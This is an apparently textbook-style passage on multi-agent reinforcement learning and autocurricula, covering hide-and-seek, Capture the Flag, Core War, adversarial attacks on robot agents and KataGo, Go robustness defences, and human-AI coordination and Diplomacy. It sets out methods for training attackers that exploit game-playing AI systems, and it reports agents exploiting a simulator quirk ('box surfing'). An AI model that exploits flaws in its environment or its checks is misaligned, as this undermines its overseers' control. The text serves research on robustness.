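Suppose agent A has settled on a strategy that is better than any slight variation of it, but worse than some very different strategy. If A learned alone, it might keep this strategy forever. But if agent B learns to counter it, A's reward falls, and ordinary reinforcement learning pushes A towards a new strategy, which then changes B's problem. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", because A reaches new situations while only trying to maximize its reward, whereas DQN had to take random actions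 to make discoveries.

Agents have to learn both to choose a new strategy, such as hiding behind a barrier, and to carry it out through a long series of small movements. A simple change in one agent's choice can therefore give its opponent a great deal to learn.

Agents that keep changing their strategies do not always keep improving. In rock-paper-scissors, they face the same three strategies over and over. Similar loops can occur in larger games if agents forget how to beat old strategies, because those strategies then start to work again. Forgetting is not always harmful, though. AlphaZero stopped playing some chess openings that it had favoured halfway through training, presumably because it had found better ones.

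Leibo and colleagues also doubt that automatic curricula are enough to make innovations build on one another. Other animals compete and cooperate too, and they suggest that humans escaped the cycles because human culture preserves old discoveries for so long. They support this argument with examples from earlier work and report no new experiment.

### What counts as progress

An agent can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better at the game. Simione and Nolfi (2019) therefore distinguish local progress (improvement against current opponents) from historical progress (against past opponents) and global progress (against new opponents). The rock-paper-scissors agents that each learned a best response to the previous agent made only local progress.

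Human-designed strategies are a useful test of global progress, as long as the agents did not train against them. Win rates in the original game cannot show whether an agent has learned skills that are useful in other tasks.

Simione and Nolfi quote the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs on the possible outcomes of an arms race between species. One side may drive the other to extinction or reach an optimum that the other can't match. Both sides may get stuck at a point where neither can easily improve, or they may cycle endlessly.

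### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI followed an arms race through hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek. One team of agents hides and the other seeks in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place so that the other team can't move them.

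Each game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. The first 40% is a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. After that, the hiders receive +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. The agents get no reward for touching boxes or ramps, so they use these objects only if it helps them hide or seek. Both teams learn through self-play with PPO, as OpenAI Five did.

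Six stages appeared in the following order.

| Stage | Team that changed | Strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Shelters | Hiders | Move boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Push a ramp against the shelter and climb over | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Take the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can move | About 110 million |
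| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter | Later still |

Each strategy was useful only because of the one before it. Ramps were of little use to the seekers until the hiders built shelters, and the hiders had no reason to lock ramps away until the seekers climbed them. The seekers took another 75 million episodes to learn to get past the shelters, but the hiders took only 10 million to counter the ramps. The hiders probably adapted faster because they already knew how to move and lock objects, whereas the seekers gained nothing until they learned to place a ramp, climb it, and drop into the shelter.

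Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage. With the ramps locked at the edge of the play area, the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But two more stages followed. The seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. They could then ride the box to the shelter, because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when they are not standing on the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. In *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, the team described strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

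About 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing, more than twice as many as in all the training before ramp defence. Researchers who stopped at 300 million episodes would have reported four stages and could reasonably have believed that learning was over. Late, unexpected changes in strategy like this also make trained agents harder to control.

The stages could not have been identified from rewards alone, because when both teams improve equally, their rewards stay level, just as they would if neither team were learning. The researchers therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how often they locked them, although this method misses any behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

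The experiment is clear evidence that each team learned to beat its current opponents. It does not show that the agents surpassed human-designed strategies, because they never played against people or hand-written programs. Box surfing was new to the game's designers, but it depends on an unrealistic feature of the simulator, so it would not work with real boxes.

### What kept the stages coming

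The number of stages depended on how much the game varied. In the main experiment, features such as wall layout and object positions changed between episodes. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer stages appeared, and some versions of the game produced only two of the six. Sometimes the agents found simpler strategies instead, such as hiders carrying boxes as shields. In a game that never changes, agents can probably do well by memorising what works in one layout, so they have less reason to learn a general method.

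The amount of experience in each update also mattered. Training runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never converged, although larger batches worked. A failed run therefore doesn't prove that a game is too simple to produce new strategies, because the batches may have been too small.

Baker and colleagues expected the environment to eventually limit the strategies agents could find, as Leibo and colleagues had argued. Once the hiders have locked every useful object, there may be nothing left for the seekers to discover. The learning opponent could use only the possibilities that people had built into the simulator, knowingly or not.

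### Do the skills carry over?

To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful outside hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same simulated world:

- Counting objects that have moved out of sight.
- Locking a box and returning to the starting point.
- Locking several boxes in an order that the agent has to discover.
- Moving boxes onto marked places.
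- Building a shelter around an object.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares the hide-and-seek agent with one that started each task untrained and one that had previously explored the world alone, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agent did slightly better than both on three of the five tasks, but had no advantage in counting objects or building shelters.

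The shelter result is the most informative because shelters were central to the hiders' strategy in training. Agents that had learned to build shelters against seekers apparently could not easily use that skill for another purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled in the network and therefore hard to adapt. On the three tasks where earlier training helped, the agents may mainly have reused their way of representing objects.

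These tests were fairly demanding because the new tasks had different goals. But they used the same simulator and similar objects, so they don't show that competition produces general intelligence.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) followed their agents through training and, unlike in the hide-and-seek study, also tested them against human players. The agents played Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and bring it back to its own. Tagging opponents sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

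The agents saw only the points the game awarded them and their own view of the game, in images of 84 by 84 pixels. They trained in teams of two on maps that changed every game. Each player takes 4,500 actions in a match, so it is very hard to tell from the final win or loss which actions were good. Agents that trained by self-play with only this final result learned nothing.

The team's answer was to let each agent have its own internal rewards. The game awards points for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. If $\rho_t$ is the event at step $t$, the agent receives the reward

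$$r_t = w(\rho_t)$$

where $w$ is a table with one number for each kind of event. Training then has two levels. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn more of these internal rewards:

$$J_{\text{inner}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(\rho_t)\right]$$

An evolutionary process changes the table itself, along with settings such as the learning rate, to raise the probability that the agent's team wins:

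$$J_{\text{outer}} = P(\text{the agent's team wins})$$

This requires a population, so the team trained 30 agents at once. Each agent played with and against others of similar skill, so that the results were uncertain enough to learn from. From time to time the system compared two agents, and if one was clearly weaker, it copied the other's network, internal rewards and settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction. Internal rewards that helped agents win therefore spread through the population, while others disappeared.

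This reduced the need for reward shaping by hand but did not remove human input. The game's designers had chosen the 13 events, all obviously connected with winning, and the agents learned how much each event should count.

### How the agents' play changed

Over 450,000 training games, the internal rewards changed along with the agents' behaviour. Early on, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for opponents capturing the flag both doubled.

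Jaderberg and colleagues divided games into two-second segments and used a program to sort them into 32 groups, so that they could study behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for. Several groups matched tactics that people use. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures increased.

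*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's later account of the work, attributes the decline in following to better teamwork, with the two agents doing different jobs. This is plausible, since two players in the same place can cover less of the map, but the training record only shows that the changes happened together and doesn't establish that one caused the other.

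The agents passed the average human rating after about 100,000 games and the rating of the stronger human players after about 180,000. Their mix of behaviours was closest to that of the human players at around 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. After that, they kept getting stronger while their play became less like that of the people in the study. Human-like tactics seem to have been a stage in their training, even though they had no human games to copy.

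### The tournament with 40 people

For the tournament, DeepMind recruited 40 people with experience of first-person video games. They played in groups of eight on maps that were new to everyone, with people and agents mixed at random as teammates and opponents. Nobody knew which players were agents, and the human players could not talk to one another.

Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

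Speed and accuracy explain only part of the agents' advantage over people. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people did. The team later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, and strong human players won only 21% of games against them.

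The participants were experienced players but not champions, and the strong group was just the best fifth of the 40. They also had only a few games to learn about their opponents. Two professional games testers had more time and could talk to each other. After six hours on one complicated map that stayed the same, they were winning consistently. They had drawn maps of the routes the agents used most and planned their own routes to avoid them. This no longer worked when the map changed every game, and they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

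This is good evidence that the agents' skills extended to new maps and unfamiliar players. It is weaker evidence that their strategy was better than the best human strategy, since the testers found a reliable counter when the map gave them time to study it. The agents were no longer learning during the tests, so they could not adapt in response.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Sakana AI tested a similar process against hundreds of human-written programs in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that run in the same circular memory of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to crash the others and be the last one running. Since instructions and data share the memory, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or its own. Some human-written warriors scatter harmful instructions through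 the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for enemies before attacking.

Digital Red Queen uses evolution and not reinforcement learning. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and rewrites the warriors, but its own weights never change. The process starts with one warrior, $w_0$. In round $t$, it looks for a new warrior that does as well as possible against all the earlier ones:

$$w_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \bar{F}_t(v)$$

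Here $\bar{F}_t(v)$ is the average fitness of a candidate warrior $v$ over repeated battles against $w_0$ to $w_{t-1}$, with new random starting positions each time.

The growing list of opponents resembles fictitious play, although here the new warrior meets all its predecessors in the same battle.

Fitness rewards warriors for surviving and for destroying opponents. A battle between $N$ warriors awards $N$ points at a constant rate, split equally among the warriors still alive at each moment. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5.

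Within each round, the search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a warrior at random from a stored collection.
2. Ask the language model to modify it in a way that might improve it.
3. Run the new version in battles to measure its fitness and behaviour.
4. Store it if it is the best found so far among warriors that behave in a similar way.

The collection groups warriors by how much memory they use and how many processes they start during a battle. This keeps weak but unusual programs available as starting points for better ones. When the researchers kept only the best warrior, the search produced worse results, especially in later rounds.

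### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate single-round search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat 89.1% of these warriors and beat or tied 96.3%, but each program alone beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

The high figure counts a human warrior as matched if any program in the collection can beat or tie it. A player would have to know the opponent in advance and choose the right program to achieve that result. The lower figure better measures how good any one program was. Like the DQN that trained against Pong's built-in paddle, these programs had specialised in beating a fixed opponent.

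The search was clearly useful, since a warrior that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. Taking the best of eight attempts for each opponent gave a collection that beat just 22.1%. These low figures suggest that the model had not simply memorised winning programs, although it had learned to program from human work and received a manual with example warriors.

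The researchers then ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human-written warriors and tested the resulting warriors on 317 human warriors that had not served as training opponents. *Generality* is the share of these that a warrior can beat or tie. On average it rose from round to round, which is evidence that the warriors improved overall and not just against recent opponents. One warrior, which the researchers selected as an example, beat 80.13% of the human programs and tied a few more. This result is not typical, and the human programs came from public collections that vary in quality.

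Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human programs, while their code remained as varied as before. Different programs seem to have independently arrived at similar general-purpose behaviour. The effect was weak, did not appear in every run, and was visible only when the researchers combined many runs. Behaviour within a run also changed less in later rounds, partly because each new warrior was a smaller share of the growing list of opponents.

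### A longer memory reduces cycles

Leibo and colleagues had warned that an automatic curriculum might keep returning to the same strategies. Kumar and colleagues measured this by counting groups of three warriors in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The total number of these cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face ten previous champions instead of one.

In Core War, generality rose at every history length tested, even when each warrior faced only the previous champion. Global progress therefore did not require a long list of opponents, although a longer list made cycling much less common. But even with the shortest history, the search in each round started from all the earlier champions, so it could still modify and reuse old strategies that no longer served as opponents.

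## Tests with opponents and partners absent from training

Kumar and colleagues tested their Core War programs against human-written warriors that were not used in training. But the people who wrote those warriors had never seen the new programs, so they could not prepare for them. An attacker trained against one particular agent is a much harder test. Playing with human partners is also a much harder test, because people don't share the habits that agents develop together. Several strong agents trained by self-play have done badly in these tests.

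### Blockers that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. Another team had trained these agents in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, drawing opponents at random from older versions. In one game, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In another, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In the sumo game, a wrestler wins if the other falls first.

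Gleave and colleagues froze the agent under attack, which they call the *victim*, and trained a new opponent, the *adversary*, to beat it. Since the victim's policy no longer changed, the adversary only had to learn a best response, as DQN does against Pong's built-in paddle. The adversary could play the victim any number of times but could not read the victim's weights. It trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

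In the running game, the normal blocker from self-play won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper never stood up either. In sumo, where falling loses the match, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Two other victims lost to the adversary less often than to normal opponents.

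To find out how the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid its movements from the runner. They fixed the blocker's position in the runner's observations at its starting value and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner cannot see its opponent, it does worse against a normal blocker but wins almost every time against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning because the sight of its body made the runner's network choose bad actions, not because it physically blocked the runner.

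The adversary won because it had found particular positions that disrupted the runner, not just because its behaviour was unfamiliar. A blocker that moved at random and one that did not move at all each won less than 1% of games, although the runner had presumably never trained against anything like them. The adversary was less successful in a version of sumo with four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe its joints instead of 24. This suggests that it needs enough control over what the victim sees.

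Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it had already met. After practice against that adversary, the runner lost to it about 10% of the time, but it forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first. The defence still achieved something, because the new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it.

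These robots were clumsy compared with people, and a stronger agent might not have had such weaknesses. Some of the same researchers tested this possibility on a program far better than any human player.

### How to train an attacker against KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns through self-play and search, as AlphaZero does, with some improvements that make training need less computation. Professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. Its strength depends on how many simulations, or *visits*, it runs before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the network alone, with no search, plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that at 4,096 visits the program is much stronger than the best human players.

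Their attacker is also a Go network with tree search, but its training differs from self-play:

1. It starts from random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, beginning with an early, weaker version that does not search.
2. When it looks ahead, it uses its own network only for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. It learns only from positions in which it is the one to move, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
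4. When it wins often enough, a later version of KataGo takes over as the opponent. After the latest version, the opponent's search increases in stages, up to 131,072 visits.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and ignore them, but under the rules that KataGo used, they stopped the surrounding area from counting. KataGo passed because it estimated that it was far ahead, the attacker passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo lost. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely. Because the attack depended on a technicality, it is weak evidence about KataGo's understanding of Go.

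Wang and colleagues then added that rule to KataGo and trained a second attacker, which found a weakness in KataGo's play. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

### The encirclement attack

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and a group with no liberties comes off the board. The attacker gets KataGo to form a group that closes into a loop, then surrounds the loop from outside. In this simplified position, KataGo plays X and the attacker plays O.

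```
O O O O O O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O . X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O O O O O O
```

The ring of 16 X stones and the four O stones inside it share their only liberty, the empty point inside the ring. If it is KataGo's turn, the obvious right move is to play there, which captures the four O stones and gives the ring enough room to survive. If KataGo plays anywhere else, the attacker takes that point and captures all 16 X stones.

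In real games, the trap develops much more slowly. In one game Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker made a small square of four stones at move 20. KataGo surrounded the square, which was dead by normal standards. From move 74, the attacker gradually encircled KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo could have saved them until move 189, and the Go expert on the team said that someone who had played for a few months might find the necessary moves. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of such a game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

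| KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The expert also picked five positions from lost games in which one good move would still have saved KataGo. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

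The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned a beginner's ranking in over 2,300 games on KGS, an online Go server. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human player in normal games, and human novices beat the attacker, which forms a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors. This loop includes one of the strongest Go programs in the world, although some theorists had argued that such loops become rare among highly skilled players of games like Go.

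People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author of the study, learned it from the attacker's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo-based program on KGS. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, though a human professional given that advantage would normally be unbeatable. He used the attack to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, at 100,000 visits each.

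Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but top professionals almost never beat either program. Other players have since used the same idea against several more Go programs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained a different attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero. That attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

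### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove a weakness that a novice can understand.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which an encirclement was under way, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues responded by training new attackers against the improved versions.

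The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. Go programs had mostly used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of top human players.

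| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost compared with defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Encirclement | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Encirclement, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Encirclement, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
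| Transformer network | Encirclement | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture stones in return. That capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

All the other attackers in the table found new versions of the encirclement. People find these versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably help it against the next. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any one known attacker, but not against attackers that can adapt.

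The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. The transformer's attacker took more than four times as much computation to train as the transformer did, mainly because it began as a copy of the original KataGo attacker and the transformer had trained only briefly. But after the arms race, the defended KataGo lost 66% of its games against the version it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. The attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could practise against.

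The network type is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against opponents with the same habits and weaknesses seldom encounters these loops, so misjudging them does not hurt its results in training. They suggest trying PSRO or the methods behind DeepNash, which aim more directly at an equilibrium, but did not test either on Go.

Other researchers have made partial progress. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. With this change, the original attacker's average success rate fell sharply from about 70%, though Tseng and colleagues note that the network still misjudged some encirclements. This result also comes from a test against an existing attacker, and the first two defences had looked good on that test too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which uses less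 computation to look for weaknesses because it searches for situations that an agent handles badly instead of training an attacker. If attacks took less computation to find, a defender could practise against many more of them.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

According to the title of a LessWrong forum post that Tseng and colleagues cite, there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against KataGo support this. He followed the normal rules, and KataGo had its usual thinking time.

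However, a program, not Pelrine, discovered the strategy, using thousands of days of processor time and unlimited access to a frozen copy of KataGo's network. Go players had studied KataGo closely for more than three years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. No one can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a human champion, and a champion who fell into the trap once would look out for it the next time. KataGo repeated the mistake in game after game because its policy did not change.

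The disagreement is partly about which quantity "superhuman" describes. If $D$ is the range of opponents that a program normally meets and $J(\pi, \pi')$ is its expected result against opponent $\pi'$, then average strength and worst-case strength are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim D}\left[J(\pi, \pi')\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi'} J(\pi, \pi')$$

Matches against champions estimate an agent's average strength, and matches against attackers trained to beat it give a lower bound on its exploitability. One such attacker wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo averages −0.95 against this attacker, close to the worst possible score. Its exploitability is therefore close to the maximum, although its average strength is far above any human's.

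Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if there is no point in a game at which an ordinary skilled person, taking over some of its decisions, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails this test because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the stones inside the ring. As a worst-case standard, human-robustness is more reasonable than zero exploitability, which no program is likely to reach in a game as large as Go.

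KataGo therefore surpasses human play in normal games, but humans can still beat it. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent may also have weaknesses that their human opponents did not find, because those opponents could not train against them for millions of games.

### Cooking with strangers

The opponents in these attacks tried to make the agent fail, but an agent can also do poorly with a human partner who wants it to do well.

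Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study this. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Both cooks then receive 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. In some kitchens the cooks easily get in each other's way, and in others they have to agree on who does what.

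Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population. They recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and used it as the training partner for a third kind of agent. The first two kinds scored very well with partners like themselves, but did significantly worse than the third kind when the partner was a model of human play.

That comparison favours agents that had practised with a similar model, so the test with real people matters more. The agents trained with the human model again did better, but by a smaller margin. They seem to have gained by adapting to what the person was doing. An agent trained by self-play has only trained with partners that do their share in the way it expects, and it can get stuck when a person does something else.

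One possible remedy is to train with a wider range of artificial partners, but the range has to include what people actually do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person who wanted to make tomato soup collected only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a varied population added onions, and the mixed soups earned no points. Its training partners had probably differed in skill but had all tried to score as many points as possible, so it had never trained with one that simply preferred tomatoes.

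A later method, CoMeDi, trains agents with partners that follow different ways of working together. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four kinds of agent in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only the CoMeDi agent scored above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human partner. The statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen, but it suggests that agents can learn to work with people without copying recorded human games.

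### Private codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players have to communicate, and agents trained through self-play develop codes that partners they didn't train with can't understand.

Hanabi players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from the others, which may name only a colour or a number. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two agents that always train together, which can settle on "blue" as a signal to play the first card from the left, whatever its colour. Agents reach superhuman scores with such codes, but a new partner would take the hint to be about blue cards, and an agent from another training run might use "red" for the same purpose.

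Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a much smaller game to explain the problem. Two players who cannot talk each choose one of ten levers, and they are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because agreeing on it pays most. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so two agents from different runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

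*Other-play* builds this reasoning into training. The designer lists the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. In Hanabi, the colours can be swapped in $5! = 120$ ways. Each time the agent plays with its copy, a random relabelling $\phi$ from this set $\Phi$ changes how the copy sees the game:

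$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right]$$

Always choosing lever 3 now earns 0.11 in training too, while the 0.9 lever still earns its full amount, so the agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever. In Hanabi, the code "blue means play the leftmost card" stops working because the partner may see the blue cards as red. Hints that depend only on which cards they point to still work.

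Hu and colleagues report that the resulting agents played well with other programs and with people. They also point out that someone has to supply the symmetries. Other-play uses no human games, but it relies on people to recognise which differences are meaningless. Agents can still learn an arbitrary code if none of the supplied symmetries affects it. For example, "any colour hint means play the leftmost card" is just as arbitrary as the rule about blue, but swapping colours doesn't affect it.

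### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player, so players rarely make much progress without cooperating. In the *no-press* version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

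Early learning agents for Diplomacy copied people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, and trained one version further through self-play. DipNet beat the popular hand-written programs. Its successors also began with human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) then introduced DORA, which learned from self-play alone.

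In a version of Diplomacy for two players, DORA was superhuman. In the full seven-player game, its results depended on which agents filled the other seats. Six copies of DORA beat a single agent trained on human games by a wide margin, but a single copy of DORA did no better than the average share of about 14% against six agents trained on human games. A weak player would have done badly in both settings, so DORA had apparently become good at a form of Diplomacy that only its own copies played.

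Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a way to combine the two kinds of learning. Their method, *piKL*, first trains a network to imitate human games. Call its policy $\tau$. When the program plans a move, it looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

The first term is player $i$'s expected score. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from human play, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. It has the same form as the magnet in magnetic mirror descent, except that the magnet is now a model of human behaviour. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the solution is

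$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\tau_i(a)\, e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau_i(b)\, e^{u_i(b)/\lambda}}$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the expected score after action $a$. As an illustration, suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, and the moves have expected scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45.

| $\lambda$ | Usual move | Less common move | Rare move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
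| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With a large $\lambda$, the program plays almost exactly as people do. With a tiny $\lambda$, it almost ignores human play and picks the move with the highest score. With a value in between, it prefers the better of the moves that people might make. The program applies the same penalty when it predicts the other players' moves, so it expects them to play sensibly but like humans. This matters because the rare move's score of 0.45 may depend on support that a human neighbour would never think of giving.

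In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves at least as accurately as pure imitation did, and it played much better. It probably played better because imitation copies people's blunders along with their conventions, while planning removes many of the blunders.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extended the penalty from planning to self-play and used it to train an agent called Diplodocus. Two versions of Diplodocus entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they came first and third in the Elo ratings. DORA had done no better than average among programs that had learned from people, so this is strong evidence that the human games helped Diplodocus. But the two agents also differ in other ways, and Diplodocus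 played against people rather than programs.

Meta's Cicero, which also negotiates in written messages, used a form of piKL to choose its moves. In 40 games of an online league in 2022, it averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero would have needed human data for its language even without the penalty, so its success doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

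### Why success in zero-sum games doesn't carry over

Human games turned out to be unnecessary in Go and very useful in Diplomacy. Part of the reason is what happens when the other player does something unexpected. Let $\pi_1^*$ be an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game that is worth $v$ to player 1. Then for every policy $\pi_2$ that the opponent might follow,

$$J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge v$$

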